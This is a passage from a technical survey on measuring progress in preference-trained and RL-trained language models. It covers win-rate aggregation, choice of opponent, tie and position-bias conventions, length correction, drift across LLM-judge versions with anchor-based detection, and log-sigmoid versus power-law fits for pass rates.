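A reported win rate is an average over prompts, and a model's lead varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model is evenly matched with opponent P on half the prompts and leads by 4 in log-odds on the other half. It wins 50% of comparisons on the first half and 98% on the second, or 74% overall. Converting 74% to log-odds gives a lead of 1.05, although the average lead is 2.

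Another opponent, Q, scores 2 higher than P on every prompt and so beats P 88% of the time. From the two converted leads, Bradley-Terry predicts that the model trails Q by 0.95 and wins 28% of the time. In fact, the model trails Q by 2 on half the prompts and leads by 2 on the rest, so it wins exactly 50%. No single score per contestant can reproduce all three win rates, even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt. The general reason, given in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), is that a weighted average of logistic functions is not usually a logistic function. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates separate scores for each prompt and combines them by fitting a new Bradley-Terry model to the averaged win rates. The resulting scores give a usable ranking but depend on the mix of prompts.

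In a scaling fit, log-odds can therefore curve even when the underlying progress is steady. If the model starts with leads over P of −1 and 3 and gains 1 on every prompt at each step, its converted lead rises by 0.60, then 0.78, then 0.90, which would look like acceleration. Fitting groups of similar prompts separately reduces the problem. Converting each prompt's result before averaging would remove it, but that requires a win probability for each prompt, because the log-odds of a single win or loss are infinite.

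### Choosing the opponent

If the opponent is too weak, the win rate soon approaches 100%, and if it is too strong, the win rate stays near zero for most of the run. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model's latent score rises by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute. Against a much stronger opponent, its win rate was still below 2% after the first tenfold increase. Against an opponent equal to the starting model, its win rate would be 50% at first, then 88%, 98% and 99.8% after successive tenfold increases. On 256 prompts, the last two rates correspond to about five losses and one loss.

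*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of opponent affects model rankings. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, making more than 850,000 comparisons in total. The paper then tested how well rankings based on a single opponent matched the ranking from all the pairs. Opponents from the middle of the field gave the best match, and the strongest and weakest gave the worst. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons did not distinguish the rivals from one another.

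A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the common opponent. This happened in 45% of cases on average with o3 as the opponent, compared with 61% for the best choice, o3 Mini. If one model is better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, detecting the difference takes 617 such prompts. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and almost 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. Changing the opponent also affected agreement with a human ranking at least as much as changing the judge did.

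Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "the middle of the field" depends on which models are being compared. In a scaling fit, those models are successive checkpoints of an improving model, including some that do not exist yet. An opponent as strong as the checkpoints in the middle of the fitted range may be much too weak for those at the end of the extrapolated range.

Some researchers use the starting model as the opponent, as *MixDPO* (2026) does to isolate the effect of preference training. The win rate then starts at 50%, which is zero in log-odds, as Gao and colleagues' formula requires. But the gap between the trained model and this opponent grows as training continues, so this choice suits short runs and small improvements.

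For a long run, it is safer to use several fixed opponents of different strengths and estimate all the latent scores together. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), each of 167 contestants played at least 400 matches against randomly chosen others. The researchers set the zero of the scale at a model about as strong as those they wanted to compare, which kept the 95% intervals for those models to about ±30 to 39 Elo points, or 4 to 6 percentage points of win rate near 50%.

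When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly, adding a new model to a pool can change every rating in it, so all the points on a curve must come from one joint fit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns that ratings from different pools cannot simply be subtracted from one another. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rating within a closed pool has no direct meaning in terms of the task. From a forecast of 200 more Elo points, a reader can work out how often the new model would beat the old one, but not whether its answers would be good enough to use.

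### Ties and answer order

Researchers handle ties in at least three ways. Suppose a model gets 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts a tie as half a win, which would give the model a win rate of 65%. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) leaves ties out in its analysis of a French chatbot arena, and doing the same here would give 71%. The formula in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) keeps ties in the total but credits neither side, which would give 50%. The log-odds of these win rates are 0.62, 0.92 and 0.

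How ties are counted hardly affects rankings in a large arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rated models on 1.8 million human comparisons, and ratings based only on decisive votes had a correlation of 0.999 with ratings that counted ties as half a win. A fitted curve is more sensitive, because the share of ties may fall as the model's lead over its opponent grows, and the three conventions would then produce curves of different shapes. Only the half-win convention uses every comparison and guarantees that the two sides' win rates add up to 100%.

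Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position. Randomizing the order, as Rafailov and colleagues did, stops this from favoring either model but compresses the curve. If the judge decides a share e of the comparisons by position alone, those comparisons become coin tosses, and the measured win rate is

(1 − e)w + e/2

With e = 0.2, a model that should win every comparison gets a win rate of only 90%. Someone fitting the curve could see it level off there and mistake the judge's limit for the model's. In practice, position probably matters less when one answer is clearly better, so the compression would be strongest near 50%.

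Asking the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped, shows how often its verdict depends on the order. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) counts a pair as a draw if the two verdicts disagree. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* averages the two verdicts, which also gives each model half a point. *Probing Preference Representations* discards such pairs. If a model wins 45 pairs in both orders, loses 15 in both, and the verdict flips on the other 40, the first two methods give a win rate of 65% and discarding gives 75%. Discarding exaggerates the lead because it removes the closest comparisons. The size of the exaggeration varies along the curve if the share of flips changes, which readers can check if a study reports that share at every point.

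### Length and style

Judges often prefer longer answers, and preference optimization often makes answers longer. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with DPO kept writing longer answers after their true win rate had stopped improving. If the judge rewards length, the win rate it awards may keep rising after that point.

The best-known correction dates from 2024. AlpacaEval 2 has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own, and its win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes. Many developers found that they could raise this number with longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction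 x, it has the form

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The θ terms are the overall quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off, so one extremely long answer cannot dominate the fit. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

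Researchers still use this correction. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports raw and length-controlled win rates side by side, and points out that a higher length-controlled rate does not show that the answers became shorter. Arena studies now correct for more than length. *What Wins a Vote?* adds differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression, so the ratings estimate how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. A simpler approach is to instruct the judge. The prompt for judging short stories in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes a reminder that longer, over-complicated stories are not necessarily better. An instruction like this is easy to add, but it gives no estimate of how much bias remains.

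A regression cannot separate a judge's preference for length from real quality that comes with length. If a model learns to include a necessary step it used to leave out, its answers get longer and better, and the length correction may remove part of the improvement. The size of the length effect may also change along the curve. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of their models' learned preferences when the models were small or the KL budget was tight. Applying one correction throughout assumes that the judge responds to length the same way at every checkpoint, but fitting a separate correction for each checkpoint adds noise to each point. Plotting average length next to the raw and corrected win rates at least shows where the correction matters.

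Length does not account for the whole decline that Rafailov and colleagues saw. When they retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, its length-corrected score was higher, but its win rate still rose and then fell. At small KL budgets, it did worse than the model trained without the penalty.

### Win rate as the target of preference learning

Despite these difficulties, Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only proper measure for evaluating preference learning. Preference data consist of prompts, pairs of answers and the judge's choice between them. Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for any evaluation based only on such data. First, when there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each always give the same answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Second, the evaluation must weight cases by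 how often they occur. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Only one family of evaluations meets both requirements. The weighting rule makes an evaluation an average over single cases, and the other requirement makes the value of each case h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and h is some strictly increasing function. Zhang and Ranganath call this average the h-win rate. If h(p) = p, it is the ordinary win rate. If h is the logit and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, it is the model's average reward minus the opponent's, so gold reward belongs to the same family as win rate.

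The argument rules out some metrics that are easier to compute. One is accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often a DPO-trained model raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. This needs no judge, but the model might never write either answer. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak one for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

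But the theorem does not help in choosing the vertical axis of a scaling fit, because it allows any increasing h, and h determines the shape of the curve. The choice of h can even change which model scores higher. If one model leads its opponent by 2 in reward on every prompt, and another ties on half the prompts and leads by 5 on the rest, the first has the higher win rate (88% against 75%) but the second has the higher average reward lead (2.5 against 2). A developer who cares how often users prefer the new model should choose the first.

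The function h also has to be applied to each case before averaging. The log-odds of an average win rate is not an h-win rate, and so neither is an Elo rating computed from pooled results, because both break the rule about weighting cases by frequency. A fitter can still work in log-odds, as long as they convert the final forecast back into a win rate.

### Extrapolating a win rate

A metric we want to maximize may not follow a simple curve. For example, best-of-n sampling shows how quickly the win rate against the starting model can approach 100%. Suppose the judge ranks answers exactly as the scorer that selects them does. The best of n answers then beats another random answer from the starting model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is 91% at n = 10, where the KL divergence from the starting model is 1.4 nats, and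 99% at n = 100, where it is 3.6 nats. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that this is close to the best win rate any method can reach at a given KL. Judges usually disagree somewhat with the scorer, so real curves rise more slowly.

Converting these win rates to log-odds removes the ceiling but also changes the shape of the curve. The log-odds of n/(n + 1) are log n, and KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the log-odds rise linearly with KL when n is large. The early rise in gold reward, by contrast, follows the square root of KL. A formula that fits gold reward or raw win rate therefore may not fit log-odds.

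Few studies have extrapolated win rates for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) plotted raw win rate against the number of preference labels on a logarithmic axis. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a larger reward model to simulate human feedback. The same reward model computed win rates on 1,000 new prompts against the model before preference training. Their method updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and requests labels for answers where the reward model is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. They project from the curves that it would need 1 million labels to match the standard method at 1 billion. This is more optimistic than *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), which concluded that the gains from additional data and compute in RL from human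 feedback quickly become limited.

The measured tenfold saving in labels is the same whether the vertical axis shows raw win rate or log-odds, because two methods with equal win rates also have equal log-odds. The projected thousandfold saving does depend on this choice, because it extends the standard method's curve from the 200,000 labels in the comparison to 1 billion. Suppose a method wins 60% of comparisons with 20,000 labels and 65% with 200,000. A straight line through these two points reaches 83.5% at 1 billion labels if it is drawn in raw win rate, but at about 10 billion if it is drawn in log-odds.

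Other recent work uses different scales. Zheng and colleagues compared their Elo fits with the average game score, not raw win rate, and Aouad and colleagues fitted gold reward. None of these studies tests raw win rates against log-odds on the same language-model runs. Anyone who has kept the individual verdicts can run that test by fitting both scales to the early checkpoints and comparing their predictions for the later ones in win-rate points. The records should include the prompt, the answer order and the answer lengths. Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent, so researchers need to know the prompt to estimate errors properly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* could not account for this because its stored results no longer identified the prompts.

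## Keeping the judge fixed across a series of measurements

Fitting a curve to win rates assumes that the same judge scored every point. But a scaling series can take months to produce, and researchers often score each checkpoint when its training run ends. If the judge changes during that time, part of the change in win rate is judge drift, which comes from the judge and not from the outputs.

Many judges are hosted models, and providers often replace them. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, as Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a study of AI peer review. Old versions also become unavailable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score school essays in Portuguese and then in English, and one stopped accepting requests before the English scoring began. A judge can also change while its version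 name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider may change the software, the hardware or the model itself behind a name, and that outsiders rarely check.

Drift is especially harmful in a scaling fit because the later points usually have the most compute. If the judge changes partway through the series, the resulting change in scores therefore looks like an effect of compute. Gao and colleagues did not have this problem because they had the weights of their gold model and could run it on any output at any time.

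### Severity, criteria and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for an output x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the output's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w gives each quality's weight in the judge's total. The offset b raises or lowers every total equally, and the increasing function g turns the total into a score on the judge's scale.

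A change in b shifts the judge's severity but keeps the outputs in the same order, so a researcher can convert old scores into new ones. A change in the relative weights in w changes what the judge rewards. Two outputs with the same old score may then get different new ones, and no formula based on the old score alone can recover the difference. If g becomes nearly flat over the range of the outputs, the judge gives good and bad outputs almost the same score.

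Pairwise comparison protects against the first of these changes because, if the verdict depends on the difference between two totals, b appears in both and cancels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed. But new weights can reverse a verdict, and a loss of resolution pulls every win rate towards 50%.

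### Experiments with successive judge versions

Several experiments from 2026 gave different versions of a judge the same outputs, which were research proposals, school essays, conference papers and answers from general-purpose chatbots. The experiments show how large drift can be, but none fitted a scaling curve or scored successive checkpoints of one model, so they don't establish its size in any given series.

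Sunkavalli's audit covered 2,377 essays and compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and severity shifted in all five. On 977 Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. It fell by 19 from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. Newer judges were not consistently stricter. The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not have revealed these shifts, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

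A change in a judge's severity can look much larger when a threshold turns scores into decisions. Guo asked models to rate submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4, and counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. The order of the papers changed much less. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' percentile estimates had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance shares differed by 44 points.

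This change came partly from what the models wrote about the papers. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the critiques written by both. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The newer Claude models raised novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. Even when a clearer prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points on the papers in that test.

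The clearest loss of resolution came from a minor update. Zhang and Yang froze a pool of machine-learning research proposals and scored them with Mistral-Small 3.1 and its successor, 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have exposed the fault. The old version was already inconsistent, and the update added 14 percentage points to the turnover seen when the same version was run again. With so many equal scores, the top 30% also depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. The collapse was specific to the task, since the judge could still distinguish good outputs from bad in a test on code reviews after the same update.

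For a scaling fit, their results with Google's Gemma may be more worrying. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the average score fell by 0.11 standard deviations, within the margin of error. But the new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A scaling series runs from weaker outputs to stronger ones, so a judge change like this near the end would make the last points too high, even though a check on the average had found almost no change.

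Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured judges' accuracy instead of their severity. They compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7), on four sets of human or reference judgments. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a statistically robust gain, and only on two of the sets; on one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed significantly in accuracy from the one before it.

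The test does not show that one MiniMax release can replace another within a series, because it compares how many verdicts each judge gets right that the other gets wrong, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Two judges that are each 80% accurate could disagree on as many as 40% of the pairs if they never err on the same pair. The effect on a curve depends on whether the disagreements favor later checkpoints over earlier ones.

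Switching to a judge from another provider can also change how the systems rank. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers decide 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already voted on. Kendall's τ between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

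### A plateau that the model does not have

The effect on a scaling curve is easiest to see with a judge that becomes less discriminating. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(z_A − z_B)))

The discrimination γ differs between judges. At γ = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and at γ = 0 either verdict is equally likely.

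In this hypothetical series, a model's true lead over a fixed opponent rises by 0.5 in log-odds at each point. The first judge has γ = 1. After the third point, a judge with γ = 0.5 replaces it.

| Point | True log-odds | Win rate, first judge | Win rate, second judge | Recorded series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
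| 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The recorded series seems to plateau at about 0.7, although the model improves by the same amount every time. With 256 comparisons per point, the dip at the fourth point would look like noise. A saturating curve would fit well, but its asymptote would be a result of the change of judge. A replacement judge with a higher γ would instead make the improvement falsely appear to accelerate.

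A twofold difference in γ between judges is realistic. Xu and colleagues estimated γ for eight judges and found values from 0.05 to 3.5. Two models from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-235B, had values of 1.42 and 2.84.

The win rate depends only on the product of γ and the lead, so halving either gives the same result, and the recorded numbers alone cannot show which one changed. Rescoring an earlier checkpoint with the second judge shows which. The third checkpoint's stored answers would get 0.62 instead of 0.73, and because the answers are the same, the difference must come from the judge. The first checkpoint would be useless for this test because it is evenly matched with its opponent, so both judges give it 0.50.

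Rescoring every checkpoint with the second judge gives the fourth column, whose values again fall on a straight line in log-odds. The slope is half the original, so a forecast from this line applies only to win rates under the second judge. Either judge is enough to show that progress has not stopped.

### Storing, pinning and rescoring

All of this depends on having the old outputs. Researchers should store the prompts, every answer from every checkpoint and the opponent's answers. They should also store the judge's raw replies and record which ones the software failed to read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Because it didn't record when this happened, Yang and colleagues could not tell afterwards how much of a large change in accuracy came from that rule.

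A researcher who has stored the outputs can wait until the last checkpoint is ready and score the whole series in one session. If the fit is needed earlier, the judge should be an open-weight model whose weights the researcher has downloaded. The prompt and sampling settings should also stay the same. In one of Zhang and Yang's tests, rewording the prompt alone partly restored Mistral-Small 3.2's ability to spread its scores.

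A hosted judge needs monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detects changes from the probabilities that some services return with each token, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints it reached through one large gateway returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then resends them at intervals. Both methods can reveal that a model has changed, but not whether the change affects the judge's scores.

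For that, the researcher needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that both the old and the new judge score. The old judge should score them at the start of the project, since it may no longer exist when the comparison becomes necessary. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls with three checks in a fixed order:

1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the new judge barely separates known good outputs from known bad ones, do not use it.
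2. If the two judges' rankings differ more than two runs of the same judge do, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. If the order is stable but more than 10% of the outputs cross the decision threshold, convert the scores using the anchors.

They set these limits after seeing some of their data, so the exact values are provisional. The second check requires running each judge twice on the same anchors, because otherwise ordinary randomness looks like drift.

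The anchors should come from the same task as the series and from early, middle and late checkpoints. An unrepresentative set can overstate or understate the shift between judges. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, Gemma 4 appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, nearly three times the figure for the wider pool. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool.

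The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays scored by both versions of the judge were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the fifth, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100. Win rates need more anchors because a single verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If two judges disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the measured change in win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 anchors and 1.4 with 1,000.

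When the judges disagree, rescoring the whole series is usually better than converting the old scores. Conversion can work for averages. Sunkavalli calculated that switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make an unchanged group of students appear to decline by 133 points, and that calibrating each version on 100 essays would remove this shift on average, leaving a typical error of 7 points. But a conversion has to assume a particular relationship between the old and new scores. In Zhang and Yang's tests, a straight-line conversion with at least 40 anchors usually repaired most of the average shift for Qwen, but it usually failed for Gemma even with 80.

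Rescoring is also cheap compared with training. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of about $0.0016 for a call to a strong hosted judge with 600 tokens of input. At that price, scoring five checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, with both answer orders, would cost about $16. Long answers might raise the cost several times over, but it would still be small.

Finally, people should label a subset of the outputs. Anchors can show that two judges differ, but only human labels can show which is closer to human preference. Agreement between judges is a weak substitute for these labels. Han found that when two cheap judges from different providers agreed on a conclusion, it was right more often than a single judge's conclusion, but the gain came from filtering out one poor judge's errors. Repeated calls to the same judge also help little. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five samples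 from the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%, because the samples mostly contained the same mistakes.

### How "Who Drifted" separates the system from the judge

Sometimes there is no time to rescore everything. A team that scores a product or a long RL run continuously may see the scores fall and need to know whether the model got worse or the judge changed. Li's method answers this with human-labeled anchors:

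1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human scores becomes the baseline.
2. As new outputs arrive, a cheap judge scores all of them and the main judge scores a sample. A first statistical test looks for a fall in quality.
3. After every fifth output, the main judge rescores one anchor, drawn at random. A second test compares its gap from the human score with the baseline.
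4. If only the first test raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the system. If only the second does, it attributes the change to the judge.
5. If both do, the verdict is still "judge", unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of outputs after the other one. That allowance is called the guard window.

The method works because the anchors are fixed. Nothing that happens to the system can alter the judge's scores for them.

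The second test takes the form of a bet that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g)

where q is the baseline gap, g is the new gap (both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier results. This bet pays if the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed pays if it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average and the expected multiplier is exactly 1. The probability that the money ever reaches some amount B is then at most 1/B, however often anyone checks. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten bets. Raising the alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 10%.

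If a new judge scores every anchor 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaling halves the difference to 0.05. With a constant stake of 1, the money then grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 new outputs.

Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. With 200 anchors, it detected a real change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. But the new judge was more lenient, and the first test detects only falling scores, so this change was unlikely to be mistaken for a worse system. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case, and the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 outputs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

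With too few anchors, the method can be wrong more often than right. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 outputs, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, because the first test raised an alarm long before the second. A verdict of "judge" also doesn't rule out a change in the system, since the method gives the same verdict when both have changed.

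In the false-plateau example, the recorded win rate never falls below its starting level, so a test for falling quality might miss the change. The anchors could still show it if they include pairs that are not evenly matched. For a series with only a few scoring sessions, rescoring all the anchors at each session and comparing the results with their first scores is enough, and the betting is unnecessary.

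### When a frozen judge is too weak

Freezing the judge prevents drift, but a judge that could distinguish the early checkpoints may fail to distinguish later ones that are stronger than it is. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained the judges on mathematics answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one whichever order the two were shown in. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

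In a scaling series, this could produce a plateau even if the judge never changes. If the true log-odds rise from 0 to 2 as before, while γ falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 as the answers improve, the win rates are 0.50, 0.61, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73. Rescoring old anchors would not reveal the problem, because the frozen judge still gives them the same scores.

Singh and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens with win rates. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so both became harder to judge as the model improved. In a scaling series the opponent stays fixed, so the verdict may become easier as the difference in quality grows. The risk is greatest when the opponent is also strong, or when the remaining improvements are in details that the judge cannot check.

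Human labels on the newest checkpoints are the most direct test. In the example, people would prefer the last checkpoint 88% of the time, while the judge gave it a win rate of 73%. Labeling 200 comparisons would easily reveal that difference. At Dubois and colleagues' prices, 200 labels at each of five checkpoints would cost about $300.

If the judge no longer scores the stronger models' answers accurately, the remedy is to choose a better one and rescore the whole series, including the early points. Singh and colleagues found that retraining judges on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, which supports using a single new judge throughout. But the replacement needs to be tested on human-labeled outputs from the same task, because size and release date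 don't reliably predict accuracy. On one of Yang and colleagues' sets of human judgments, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was 77% accurate and the 1.7-billion-parameter one was 78% accurate.

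## Fitting pass rates and benchmark accuracy

Pass rates largely avoid judge drift, because an automatic checker always gives identical answers the same verdict. Choosing which curve to fit is harder. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so every rising curve must eventually flatten, but most RL runs end before it is clear where. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens, while several groups have since described their results with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both curves can fit the same measurements almost equally well and still give quite different forecasts.

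### The log-sigmoid curve

For the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL, Khatri and colleagues use the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the total gain that unlimited compute would bring. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steep the curve is. If s is the share of the gain made at compute C, then s/(1 − s) = (C/C_mid)^B, so doubling the compute multiplies s/(1 − s) by 2^B. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is a symmetric S that is steepest at the midpoint.

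Their standard recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model has A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, (2,542 / 16,000)^1.92 is 0.029, so the share of the total gain reached is 1/1.029, or 0.972. Converting this share into a pass rate requires a starting rate, R₀. With an assumed R₀ of 0.30, the total gain is 0.610 − 0.30 = 0.31, and the predicted pass rate is 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.972 = 0.601. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute and assumed starting rates.

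| GPU-hours | Share of gain | Pass rate if R₀ = 0.20 | Pass rate if R₀ = 0.30 | Pass rate if R₀ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,542 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.455 | 0.505 |
| 8,000 | 0.900 | 0.569 | 0.579 | 0.589 |
| 16,000 | 0.972 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.604 |
| 32,000 | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.608 | 0.608 |

The starting rate matters a lot at the midpoint but hardly at all beyond 16,000 GPU-hours. By then, each doubling of compute leaves about a quarter of the remaining distance to the asymptote, so going from 16,000 to 32,000 adds less than one percentage point.

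### Why a power law overshoots

Pretraining fits normally use a power law, which for a pass rate would be

R(C) = A − D/C^B

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this form on their 100,000 GPU-hour run, where the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the asymptote fell to 0.74. The log-sigmoid gave 0.645 both times.

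At high compute the two forms are the same. Write x for (C_mid/C)^B. When C is much larger than C_mid, x is small and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x, so

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(1 − x) = A − (A − R₀) · C_mid^B / C^B

This is the power law with D = (A − R₀) · C_mid^B. The approximation is off by x²/(1 + x) of the total gain, which for the standard recipe is about 1% at 8,000 GPU-hours and 50% at the midpoint.

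The disagreement therefore comes from the early part of the run. On a logarithmic compute axis, a power law is steepest at the left and flattens steadily from there. The long run's midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours, so the pass rate accelerated over much of the fitted range. According to the fitted log-sigmoid, the model had made 3% of its gain by 1,500 GPU-hours, 21% by 5,000 and 93% by 50,000. A power law can accommodate the acceleration only by becoming almost straight, which pushes its asymptote far above the data. The researchers got the right asymptote from a power law only when they fitted it to the later part of the run, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when little of the gain was left to predict.

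Throwing away early points is also expensive in RL. Even the longest run produced only about 75 points.

### How well the data determine the asymptote

Each of those points is precise, because with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, random variation between attempts adds a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. The error margin of 0.02 for the asymptote reflects the larger variation between training runs, which is up to 0.015 in either direction.

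Dropping the points before 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, made little difference to the fit for the long training run. A fit from zero to 50,000 GPU-hours gave the same asymptote as the fit without those points, 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The cutoff matters more for unstable recipes, whose results may level off briefly at the start. Khatri and colleagues chose the cutoff by trial and error, so researchers with a different dataset or batch size should look for their own.

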